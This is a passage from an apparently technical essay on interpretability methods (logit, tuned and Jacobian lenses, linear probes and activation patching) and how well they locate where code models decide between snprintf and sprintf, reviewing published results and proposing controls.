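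A lens could predict the output from features that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the state that most affected the lens's output. They removed each direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value, first for the lens and then for the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. Directions that hardly affected the lens still had some effect on the model, as one would expect if later blocks use information that an affine map can't.

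Another test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the components along the ten most important directions with values from other text and compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The changes agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

A lens can also keep working after some further training of the model. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence. This is useful because many code models are adapted from general ones. But all these results are averages over many tokens, so a lens can score well on them and still misread a particular function name.

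### A last-layer anomaly in Qwen and Gemma

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison on newer models. It compares the logit lens with tuned lenses trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens, applied at a given layer, ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary. One family of 564 prompts tests geography, with items such as "Paris is the capital of".

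At layer 27 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the logit lens got 0.2% of the geography prompts right and the tuned lens got 57.6%. The study attributes the difference to a mismatch in normalisation.

How relevant this result is to snprintf again depends on what the layer number means. The model has 28 blocks, and the study writes $h_0$ for the embedding, which would make layer 27 the state entering the last block. In that case the result closely parallels the reported curve, because one block before the output the logit lens can barely detect the answer, while an affine map can read it on more than half of the prompts.

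If layer 27 is instead the output of the last block, the logit lens should have reproduced the model's answers exactly. A score near zero would then suggest a coding error, such as normalising twice. Training the tuned lens could have hidden this error, because a matrix that divides each coordinate by its gain cancels the extra normalisation. The logit lens's code therefore still needs checking even if the tuned lens gives good results.

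In Gemma-2-2B, translation raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%, but it didn't remove the drop at the last layer. The study infers that Gemma represents information differently at the last layer. A poorly trained translator at that layer would give the same result, and the lens's KL divergence there would help to tell the two explanations apart. Gemma answers 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly, fewer than the lens does at layer 22, so a tuned lens reading is not simply an early copy of the model's output.

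The study also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the states. On sequences such as the days of the week, the network found the right token more than 90% of the time from layer 5, while the logit lens found nothing before layer 18. Tuned lenses found the token only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, which the study takes as evidence that the early encoding is nonlinear. That may be right, but the comparison favours the network because it was trained on the task's own prompts, while the lenses were trained on web text.

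The logit lens worked better for choosing where to steer. The study added steering vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how much each raised the probability of a target word. It then looked at the layer where each lens was most accurate. The table gives the effect of steering at that layer as a share of the effect at the layer where steering worked best.

| Prompts | Layer chosen with the logit lens | Layer chosen with the tuned lens |
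|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The proposed explanation is that a steering vector has to pass through the model's real readout, which has no translator. Some of these results rest on very little data, since the target word was the right answer to only three of the analogy prompts and four of the word changes. But if the explanation holds, it weakens one argument for the single-layer account of insecure code. A repair may work best at the last layer because states there line up with the unembedding matrix, even if earlier layers determined the choice. In their own case studies, Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that the parts of the model where a behaviour was most visible weren't always the best places to intervene.

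### An early reading without an early choice

Suppose a researcher trains a translator on the state before the last block, and it clearly decodes snprintf. Models D and C show why this doesn't mean the model had already selected snprintf.

An affine map recovers model D's finished choice, $c$, exactly. In model C, the last block still has to combine the facts $a$ and $b$, and the final margin is

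$$-1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 1.5ab.$$

An affine map can't produce the product $ab$. If the four combinations of facts are equally common, the least-squares fit drops that term and leaves $-1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b$. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, which gives somewhat different values. The table shows both fits for model C. For the variant that chooses snprintf when exactly one fact holds, both methods give the same fit.

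| $a$ | $b$ | Model C, final margin | Least-squares fit | KL fit | Exactly-one variant, final margin | Either fit to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +3 | +1.5 | +2.3 | −3 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.3 | +3 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.3 | +3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −4.5 | −6.8 | −3 | 0 |

With both fits, the lens predicts the right function in all four cases of model C, even though only the last block combines the two facts. With the KL fit, the lens gives snprintf a probability of 0.91 when both facts hold, compared with 0.95 in the final output. On a plot, the jump at the last layer would almost disappear, and the choice of function would appear to happen one block earlier than it does. The lens fails completely only on the variant.

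This happens because the two facts together help predict what the last block will do, and training adjusts the lens to use them. So when a choice can be decoded early with a tuned lens, we know only that an affine map of the state predicts it. The model may or may not apply anything like that map before its last block.

The pattern of readings is more informative than their sign. With $\hat m$ for the lens's margin and subscripts for the signs of the two facts, a researcher can calculate

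$$\hat m_{++} - \hat m_{+-} - \hat m_{-+} + \hat m_{--}.$$

For model C this is zero under both fits, because no affine map can make the effect of one fact depend on the other. In model D, an earlier layer has already combined the facts, so it is $3 + 3 + 3 - 3 = 6$, the same as for the final margins. The test needs prompts that vary the two facts independently, for example by pairing a small or large buffer with short or long input.

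The result won't be as clean in a real model, because the final normalisation slightly distorts the readings and a state with thousands of coordinates may contain something like $ab$ by chance. A clearly positive value would show that the combination is readable before the last block, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

### The Jacobian lens

Model C illustrates a broader complaint about the tuned lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes a replacement for it. According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in models, the paper argues that the tuned lens learns correlations rather than causes. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. For example, a model asked how many legs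 a web-spinning animal has might first represent "spider" and later "eight". If the early state is enough to predict "eight", the tuned lens is trained to show "eight" immediately, which hides the intermediate step.

The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change in an intermediate state affects the final state. For a single prompt, the matrix of these effects is the Jacobian, $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$, where $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same or a later position. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

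$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. The matrix $J_\ell$ is computed from the model's derivatives, so no loss function rewards it for anticipating what later layers compute.

In one example, the lens revealed a bug while Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading code. Readings in roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switched from general concepts to the next token. That switch is consistent with a late conversion into vocabulary, and it appears even though the lens is designed to correct for changes in encoding.

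However, the lens doesn't answer the snprintf question by itself. Its readings show what a state tends to make the model say now or later, and *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns that they aren't predictions of the next token. When a coding assistant is about to write sprintf, the lens might well show snprintf because the model could mention the safer function in a later comment.

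Even if we ignore later positions, the lens gives the same reading for models C and D on the prompts of most interest, those that lead to snprintf. In model D, the last block adds $6 + c$ to the margin. The derivative with respect to $c$ is 1, so the lens reads $-6 + c$. In model C, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1.5 + 1.5b$, which averages 1.5 over the four cases. The derivative with respect to $b$ also averages 1.5, so the lens reads $-6 + 1.5a + 1.5b$. Both expressions equal −3 on the snprintf prompts. The reading is negative even though the model chooses snprintf, because derivatives leave out the constant that the block adds on every prompt.

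Averaging also hides how the effect of $a$ depends on $b$. In the exactly-one variant, raising $a$ lowers the margin when $b$ is +1 and raises it by the same amount when $b$ is −1. These effects average to zero, so the lens reads −6 on every prompt, as the logit lens does.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a version that might lose less. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. If the clusters happened to separate long inputs from short ones, buffer size in model C would have an effect of 3 in one cluster and none in the other. In model D, $c$ would have an effect of 1 in both. Clusters formed from general text are unlikely to match such a specific distinction, but a researcher could group the prompts by the two facts directly.

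### Rare tokens and flat curves

The opposite result is just as easy to misread. A tuned lens might give snprintf a probability near zero until the last block, as reportedly happened in the security study. That would be evidence that no affine map can read the choice earlier only if the lens works properly for this token. It may not, because its training loss is an average over general text, where snprintf is extremely rare.

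Suppose the choice between snprintf and sprintf comes up once in every million tokens. A training run on 66 million tokens then includes 66 examples. If the model gives snprintf a probability of 0.25 in each and the lens gives it 0.001, the lens is wrong by about 1.7 bits at those positions. Fully correcting this error would lower the average loss by only 0.0000017 bits, too little to notice.

If the last block rotates every state in the same way, the lens can learn the rotation from common words and apply it to a rare token like snprintf. The lens is most likely to miss a choice that lies along a direction ordinary text hardly uses. In model D, suppose the coordinate $c$ is almost always zero outside C code. Training then does little to change the weight on $c$, which starts at zero, so the lens still reads a margin of −6 from a state that contains the finished choice. Every translator starts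 as a logit lens, so the two curves will agree wherever training has had no effect, and their agreement in the reported case may show only that.

Some ways of saving memory make this worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested a loss that scores only the model's 256 most probable tokens at each position, which cut peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. When snprintf is not among those 256, the loss provides no information about it. They also offer a version that samples the remaining tokens, so that it matches the full loss on average.

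In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined how token frequency affects tuned lens readings. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early predictions. They conclude that a model's early predictions are based on token frequency and are refined in later layers using more context.

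They considered whether the lens itself might cause this, since frequent tokens dominate a KL loss. They tested this by training a new lens in which errors on the token "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most common early prediction, so they rejected this explanation. They also found that, for tokens of all frequencies, the average probability under the tuned lens matched the average in the final output.

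These checks are reassuring about common words, but they don't test whether the lens can detect a rare one. A lens can get a token's average probability right without responding to context. If snprintf has an average probability of one in a million, a lens that assigns it that probability at every position matches the average perfectly but never shows when the model is about to write it. The bias measure of Belrose and colleagues has the same limitation because it also compares averages over text.

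The lens's timing did match the models' behaviour on a coarser question. Gupta and colleagues took the state from a run in which the model had to answer "positive" or "negative" and copied it into a run where the options were the letters A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a later one. The tuned lens correctly predicted where this switch occurred in three of four models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, the newest of them, where words outside the set of options took up many of the lens's top ranks.

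Their results also suggest how late to expect a function name to appear. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The first token of a three-token factual answer emerged around layer 27 of Pythia's 32. A function name that rose only in the last block would be later than any of these averages.

### Fitting a translation to this choice

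Most of these problems come from using a general lens for a specific question. The simplest improvement is to train the translator on C code, with many places where the model has to choose between similar functions. It's even better to drop the rest of the vocabulary and fit the margin itself. With $m_i$ for the model's final margin on prompt $i$, the researcher looks for the number $\alpha$ and the vector $u$ that minimise

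$$\sum_i \left(m_i - \alpha - u \cdot h_{L-1}^{(i)}\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The final normalisation divides each state by its size, so first multiplying each margin by that size may give a cleaner fit.

The penalty matters because $u$ has thousands of entries. With a few hundred prompts, an unpenalized fit could reproduce any set of margins perfectly, including random ones. The researcher therefore has to test the fit on held-out prompts, and should hold out whole programs so that the same program doesn't appear on both sides of the split with different variable names. A suitable score is the share of the variation in the held-out margins that the fit explains, which would be 1 for model D, two thirds for model C and zero for the exactly-one variant.

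An intermediate score is ambiguous, because noise or too few prompts could also lower model D's score to two thirds. The researcher can reduce the ambiguity by repeating the fit with more and more prompts. If the score keeps rising, the fit still needs more data. If it levels off well below 1, the last block is probably doing something that an affine map of this position's state can't.

Holding out function pairs is a stricter test. The researcher trains one shared translator on the margins of many harmless pairs, such as fmin and fmax, and then applies it to snprintf and sprintf. This training doesn't teach the translator that small buffers and long inputs call for snprintf. If the translator can still recover the choice one block early, the model must already have something closer to a finished preference at that point, stored in the same form as its other choices. This would be much better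 evidence for re-encoding than success with a translator fitted to snprintf alone. Failure would be less informative, since the model might store security-related choices in a different form.

Researchers should report any lens's error on the token in question as well as its average error. They can check whether the lens detects snprintf at all by using a separate set of prompts where the model probably predicts that token in early layers, such as code with the same call on each of the ten preceding lines. If the curve also stays flat until the last block on these prompts, a flat curve on other prompts is weak evidence that the model computes the token only in that block.

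Trained lenses sometimes fail in late layers. *LatentLens* (2026) used the recipe of Belrose and colleagues to train lenses at the image positions of models that take images as input. In one model, the readings at layers 24 to 31 were 31 to 44 percentage points less interpretable than the logit lens's, even though every translator started as a logit lens. Image positions are an unusual case, but a curve for snprintf would depend on those same layers.

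The average error is still useful for comparing models. Lopardo and colleagues measured how much KL divergence remained after training translators for two versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, it was about 9.2 bits in the version that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and 7.0 bits in the version with separate matrices. The two versions also had somewhat different training data, so the matrices may not explain the whole gap. Even so, when the same token appears at a later layer in one model family than in another, it may be because the first family's states are harder to translate.

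A translator can also help locate a change within the last block. Pettyjohn and colleagues place lenses at six points in every layer, including the outputs of the attention part and the MLP. A researcher could fit the margin to the state entering the last block, then to the state after attention has added its output. If only the second fit works on held-out prompts, attention probably brought in the missing information from earlier in the code.

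## What early detection by a classifier does and does not show

Fitting the final margin uses the model's own output as the target. Most studies of insecure code instead train a probe on a yes-or-no label that the researchers choose, such as whether code is vulnerable, and look for the layers where the probe succeeds. The claim that models hold security information from the earliest layers is based on such a probe.

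### How a probe is trained

The researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records the state at one position after a chosen layer, and fits a classifier to those states. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe for a two-way label estimates

$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid h_\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h_\ell+\alpha)}},$$

and training adjusts the vector $u$ and the number $\alpha$ until the right labels get high probability. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

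*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes for nine vulnerability types on pairs of secure and vulnerable code. The probes were right 69%, 79% and 82% of the time for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. When asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, the same models were right 51%, 49% and 40% of the time. The last figure is below chance partly because many answers were unusable. The paper concludes that the models have precise knowledge of vulnerabilities that prompting doesn't elicit.

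This is the usual argument for "the model already knows", and it has some merit. But each probe learned from about 50 to 150 labelled examples, while the prompt contained four, so some of the knowledge may have come from the labels. As with the fitted margin, only accuracy on new examples counts, and it should be compared with a simpler classifier's accuracy on the same data.

### Perfect accuracy at layer 0

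In the reported case, a probe perfectly separated secure from insecure contexts at layer 0. How much this shows depends on what the probe read.

If layer 0 is the embedding of the last token, the state in a Llama-style model depends on that token alone. Two prompts that end in the same token have identical states, so no probe could tell them apart, and perfect accuracy would mean only that the two groups ended differently. If the researchers averaged the embeddings of all $n$ tokens in the prompt, the central part of the probe's score would be

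$$u\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{t_i} = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\,(u\cdot e_v),$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $n_v$ is the number of times it occurs. This is a weighted word count. Each token has a fixed weight, and word order plays no part.

If layer 0 is instead the output of the first block, attention has already combined information from earlier tokens once, and the MLP can respond to some combinations of them, so a probe there could detect a little more than words. But one block can do little of the computation needed to determine that a particular buffer is too small for a particular input, so the simplest explanation of a perfect score is that the two sets of prompts contained different words.

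### Controls for a probe

A bag-of-words baseline tests this explanation. The researcher counts how often each token appears in each prompt and trains the same kind of classifier on those counts, using the same train-test split. If the baseline also reaches 100%, the probe's accuracy adds no evidence that the model recognises danger.

A classifier can probably distinguish secure code from vulnerable code fairly well using word counts alone. As part of their training method, Huang and colleagues raised a token's score when it appeared in secure programs and lowered it when it appeared in vulnerable ones. `format` ended at −1, the lowest possible score, and `os` at −0.45, while `NULL` reached 0.99 and `subprocess` 0.75. Anyone with this list could often guess which program in a pair was secure without understanding either program.

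Wording can also predict what a model will write. *The Language of Security* (2026) varied the phrasing of requests for C, Java and Python code and found that certain parts of a sentence and their position in the prompt significantly changed how often open models produced insecure code. A good baseline should therefore include word positions as well as counts.

Another control uses random labels. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models work out the results of short programs, cites John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) for the warning that a probe's accuracy may partly reflect its own capacity to learn. In Hewitt and Liang's control, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. The more its accuracy on the real labels exceeds its accuracy on the random ones, the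 less memorisation can explain. For C code, a researcher could assign the random labels to variable names or prompt templates. Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt is a much weaker control, because accuracy on new prompts will then be near 50% however much the probe has memorised.

Matched prompts remove the difference in words altogether. Suppose each of these declarations comes before the same code, which writes a long username into `name`:

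```c
char name[8], line[512];
char name[512], line[8];
```

Only the first version is dangerous, but both contain the same tokens and end the same way, so a word count can't tell them apart. Half the prompts should declare the buffers in the opposite order, to rule out a probe that only tracks which number comes first. A probe that still succeeds must be using information about which size belongs to which buffer.

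It also helps to test the probe on a vulnerability type absent from its training data, but that type needs to be different enough from the training types. Huang and colleagues tested their repair method, though not their probes, on four types left out of training. One was buffer overflow, which is closely related to the out-of-bounds reads and writes included in training.

### Danger, the right answer and the model's choice

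Even a well-controlled probe may detect something other than the choice between snprintf and sprintf. It may detect that the context is dangerous, that snprintf is the right function, or that the model will write snprintf. These made-up cases show how the three can differ:

| Situation | Dangerous context? | snprintf needed? | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long username, 16-byte buffer | Yes | Yes | sprintf |
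| The same task, worded differently | Yes | Yes | snprintf |
| Unchecked input reaches a system command, but the next call prints one integer into 64 bytes | Yes | No | sprintf |
| Short fixed text, large buffer | No | No | snprintf, out of habit |

Only a probe that predicts what the model will write directly tests when the model makes its choice. In the exactly-one variant of model C, separate probes can decode the buffer size and the input length perfectly before the last block, but no linear probe can decode the choice there. A classifier can therefore detect danger perfectly before the last block even when the last block computes the choice from those features.

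The second-hand figures for the reported case support the same conclusion. The models wrote secure code only 6.7% of the time. If the probe and the code generation used the same prompts, the probe's perfect accuracy can't have come from detecting the models' choices, because the models mostly wrote insecure code in contexts that the probe classified correctly.

To label the model's choice, the researcher runs the model. Just before the function name, the label is the sign of the final margin. At earlier positions, the researcher lets the model finish the line, always taking the most probable token, and records which function it writes. If the model samples its tokens instead, the label should be the share of many runs that contain snprintf.

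Every prompt should then require snprintf, so that detecting danger doesn't improve a probe's score. With a success rate of 6.7%, 1,000 such prompts would yield only 67 successes, and a classifier that always predicted "sprintf" would be 93.3% accurate. A better score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A high AUC before the last block still wouldn't prove that the choice was finished, because a linear probe also succeeds on model C.

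### Predicting insecure code before the model writes it

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) ran the closest published test of this kind in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. They made small changes to coding prompts, 18 for each token, and ran functional and security tests on the programs that three models then wrote. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to drop a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Probes used the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program would both work and be secure.

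The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each model, which is better than guessing but far too low to show that the model had already made its decision. Scores varied little with depth. They were slightly lower in the shallowest layers, rose over the first third of the network and then levelled off. In CodeLlama, the last of 80 layers scored 0.702 in cross-validation, compared with 0.704 for the best layer.

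The probes did better when security depended on adding a check or transformation for untrusted input (mean AUC 0.753) than when it depended on one local choice, such as a safer algorithm or parameter (0.674). The choice between snprintf and sprintf looks more like a local choice. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that models determine a function's overall structure early but select individual words only when they reach them. They sorted the vulnerability types by hand and acknowledge that the grouping needs independent verification.

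Their explanation is about position in the text, whereas the snprintf question is about layer depth at a single position. Even if a model favors neither function at the end of the prompt, its middle layers may still determine which one it writes when it reaches the function name. Sternfeld and colleagues propose probing during generation, which would help test this.

The 0.70 may also overstate how much security information the probes detect. The paper describes a stratified train-test split, but not one that keeps all changes to the same token in the same set. A probe could therefore learn which points in a prompt usually lead to bad code when damaged. The label also combines security with working code, and probes for working code alone gave similar results.

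### Where the vulnerability signal is strongest

Huang and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer of five code models to detect vulnerable patterns. They measured the probes' confidence rather than their accuracy:

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Confidence at peak | Confidence at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 32 | 9 | 0.9995 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 36 | 9 | 0.890 | 0.333 |
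| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24 | 7 | 0.661 | 0.498 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 32 | 22 | 0.795 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 27 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

According to the paper's abstract, the signal is strongest in intermediate to upper layers and declines towards the output. The decline appears in four of the five models, but in three of them the signal peaks only 26% to 30% of the way through the layers. Huang and colleagues' method combines the last four layers, so in those three models it doesn't use the layers where the probe was most confident.

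Confidence is hard to interpret. A probe can become less confident while still classifying every example correctly. If confidence means the probability given to the correct label, the 0.333 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is worse than always answering 0.5. Yu and colleagues' probes, apparently applied to the last attention block of the same model, were 69% accurate on data from the same original collection, so the information was probably still present at the end of the network.

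Both studies used pairs of finished programs, one secure and one vulnerable. The insecure call was already in the text, so the probes tested recognition of flawed code, not the state of a model about to choose a function.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) controlled for words much better. Each prompt showed a secure and an insecure version of the same program, marked (A) and (B) in random order, and asked the model to choose one. The researchers then added each answer in turn and recorded the model's state there, so the two runs differed only in the letter. They averaged the differences between the states for secure and insecure answers to get a direction for code security.

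In Llama 3.1 8B, secure and insecure answers separated clearly at layer 15 but not at layers 5 or 25. The plots show only the second principal component, so the answers might separate along other directions at those two layers. The separation at layer 15 is good evidence that the middle layers represent which program is secure, but it isn't evidence about the model's own choice, because the researchers supplied the answers.

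Wendlinger and colleagues claim that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them. They compared the security direction with the states at each token of generated code. In their example, a password function using the outdated MD5 algorithm had strongly negative values, while a secure version had positive ones. But once "MD5" is in the text, a negative value may only reflect what has already been written. Evidence that the model was aware before the choice would have to come from the state that produces the token.

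They also say that models distinguish types of vulnerability around layers 20 to 25, after the general security direction appears. Their classifier scores don't fit that order. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, peaked at 0.72 at layer 14 and was between 0.44 and 0.48 from layer 20 to layer 25. The classifier was given only two dimensions of each state, so a low score doesn't mean the information was missing.

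These results support part of Sandoval's account, since models do represent something about security long before the output. But the signal is strongest in the middle layers and then weakens along a fixed direction, which doesn't look like a signal that stays unchanged from layer 0 and takes effect at the end. A probe can't show whether it weakens because the middle layers have already used it or because later layers encode it differently.

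### Information the model can't yet use

Chen and colleagues address this by pairing a probe with a second reading that uses the model's own later layers. They gave models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they used a linear probe to predict the answer from the state at the last position of the prompt. They call the answer "available" from the first layer where the probe's prediction is correct.

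For the second reading, they ran the model on the question alone, without the program. They replaced the last position's state at the same layer with the state from the full run, then ran the remaining layers. From the resulting logits, they subtracted those of an unaltered run on the question, which removed any preference for a digit due to the question itself. They called the answer "ready" at the first layer where this reading and the probe are both right.

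In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, readiness came 10.7 layers after availability on average, or about 38% of the network's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. So a probe can succeed many layers before the model can use the state in this way. This is the strongest support here for the idea that a signal can be present but unused.

The size of the gap is less certain. Readiness requires a correct probe, so by definition it never comes before availability, although in about a quarter of cases the probe was neither first nor tied for first to be right. Recording the first correct layer also favours early lucky guesses. Ten independent random guesses among ten digits would include at least one correct guess 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues gave the probe an extra "no digit" option to limit lucky guesses, and report that their main findings held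 when they required two or three correct layers in a row.

Early probe success also indicated little about how a model would fail. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of cases in which the answer became ready but the output was still wrong rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When they increased the depth of function calls from one to three, the main change was a rise from 19.1% to 57.4% in the share of cases in which the answer never became ready and no digit clearly led in the late layers. In both experiments, the layer where the probe first found the answer hardly changed.

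The same distinction applies to insecure code. A preference for snprintf might never become usable, which fits Sandoval's description of an inert signal, or it might become usable and then be outweighed by something in the late layers, which fits his description of competition at the output.

Late layers affected the result in one set of programs. Chen and colleagues compared loops with the same steps written out one by one. The probe could decode the answer at similar depths in both versions, but from layer 22 onwards the model favoured the correct digit more strongly for loops. Copying the MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the matching written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. An MLP output from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none of the answers. This late contribution was specific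 to the program, but it came before the last layer.

Readiness doesn't mean that the model has already selected the token, because the remaining layers can still compute. If a researcher transferred the state from just before the last block into a new run, model C would produce snprintf as reliably as model D, since its last block would combine the two facts there too. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may still need information from the original code.

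For snprintf, the gap would have to be far longer than any average that Chen and colleagues found: a signal available at layer 0 would go unused through almost the entire network, until layer 31. Their probes were also trained to detect the correct answer, whereas the security probe was apparently trained to detect a dangerous context, which may be readable long before the right function name is. A comparable test would train the probe on the function the model goes on to write, and transfer the states into neutral C code that stops just before a function name. If states from the middle layers already moved the margin towards snprintf there, the security information would not be inert, even with a flat logit lens curve.

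## Swapping and altering internal states

Chen and colleagues used patching, which means moving a state into a new run and letting the remaining layers finish. Patching avoids the main weakness of a lens, which needs an outside readout that fits each layer's encoding. In patching, the model's own later blocks decode the state, and training has already fitted each block to the encoding it receives. If the choice of snprintf lies along a direction that the unembedding matrix can't decode, the last block can still move it into one that the matrix can, as it does in a normal run.

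In exchange, patching gives no picture of what a state contains. It shows only how much the output changes when the state does.

### One pair of prompts, layer by layer

The researcher needs a donor prompt, after which the model writes snprintf, and a recipient prompt, after which it writes sprintf. Both should have the same number of tokens, end in the same token and otherwise differ as little as possible. The two declarations in the previous section, which differ only in which buffer has 8 bytes and which has 512, would make a good pair if the model responds to the difference. The procedure has three steps:

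1. Run both prompts. Record the final margins and the state after every block at the position just before the function name.
2. Run the recipient prompt again, but overwrite the state after block $\ell$ at that position with the donor's state. Let the later blocks run as usual.
3. Record the new margin, $m_\ell$, and repeat for every layer.

The recovery at layer $\ell$ is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

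$$r_\ell = \frac{m_\ell - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

If the donor's margin is +3, the recipient's is −3 and the patched run's is 0, the recovery is 0.5. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. When the donor's and recipient's margins are close, the denominator is tiny and the result is unstable, so it's safer to average the numerator and denominator separately over many pairs before dividing.

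Copying the snprintf state into the sprintf run shows whether that state is enough to produce snprintf, while doing the reverse shows whether the model can still produce snprintf without the snprintf state.

A LessWrong post, *A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in Phi 1*, describes nearly this procedure on a small code model. In SQL injection, an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Using eight pairs of prompts, the experiment copied the state at the last position from the safe run into the unsafe one and measured how much this changed the margin between a set of "safe" tokens and a set of "unsafe" ones. One of the safe tokens, `%s`, also occurs in unsafe queries built by string formatting, so part of any shift may be unrelated to safety. Measuring the margin between two function names avoids this problem.

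### Results that the set-up guarantees

The experimental setup fixes two points on the recovery curve in advance. At the embedding, recovery is 0, because both prompts end in the same token and the patch replaces a vector with an identical one. After the last block, recovery is 1, because the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix use only the state at this position, which the patch has replaced with the donor's. Every such curve therefore goes from 0 to 1, whether the model is choosing between snprintf and sprintf or between two capital cities.

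So the informative number is the recovery after the second-to-last block, since full recovery after the last block is no evidence that the model makes the choice there. Copying the states at every position is uninformative at any layer, because the later blocks then compute everything from the donor run's states.

Steering after the last block has a similar guarantee. Suppose the researcher adds $\alpha u$ to the final state of a model with RMSNorm. With $v$ for the direction that separates the two tokens (gains included, as before), the new margin is

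$$m' = \frac{v\cdot h_L + \alpha\, v\cdot u}{\mathrm{rms}(h_L + \alpha u)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so only the numerator determines which function ranks higher. If $u$ points even slightly towards snprintf, so that $v\cdot u > 0$, every $\alpha$ larger than $-(v\cdot h_L)/(v\cdot u)$ puts snprintf ahead of sprintf. The same calculation works for any two tokens in the vocabulary, such as fmin and fmax, regardless of how the model computed its original ranking.

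The second-hand account of the reported case places both the patching and the steering at layer 31. If that is the output of the last block, the patching result was certain beforehand, and a steering vector that points towards safer tokens was bound to make them more likely. Sandoval argues that a failure in one place can be fixed in one place. That may be true, but a successful fix in one place doesn't show that the failure began there. All of the model's output passes through its last layer, so a repair there can work wherever the failure began.

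If layer 31 is instead the input to the last block, the results are a little more informative. A full recovery from patching would make transport in the last block unlikely, but models D and C, which store a finished choice and two separate facts respectively, would both still show it. A steering vector added at this point reaches the output in two ways, because the residual stream carries it past the block while the block also responds to it. Before the final rescaling, the change in the margin is

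$$\alpha\, v\cdot u \;+\; v\cdot\big[F_L(h_{L-1}+\alpha u) - F_L(h_{L-1})\big].$$

The part $\alpha\, v\cdot u$ of the steering effect bypasses the block, and the rest comes from the block's response. In model D, a vector that raises the stored choice $c$ by 6 and one that raises the readable margin by 6 both change the output from sprintf to snprintf, but the first works entirely through the block's response and the second entirely through the bypass. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher can steer once normally and once with the block's update frozen at its unsteered value. If the two runs give almost the same margin, the repair doesn't depend on anything the last block computes.

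The 74% drop in insecure code is a useful practical result, since a vector that only made certain tokens more likely everywhere might well have damaged the code. But we can't infer from the drop which layer caused the problem.

### Patching parts of the last block

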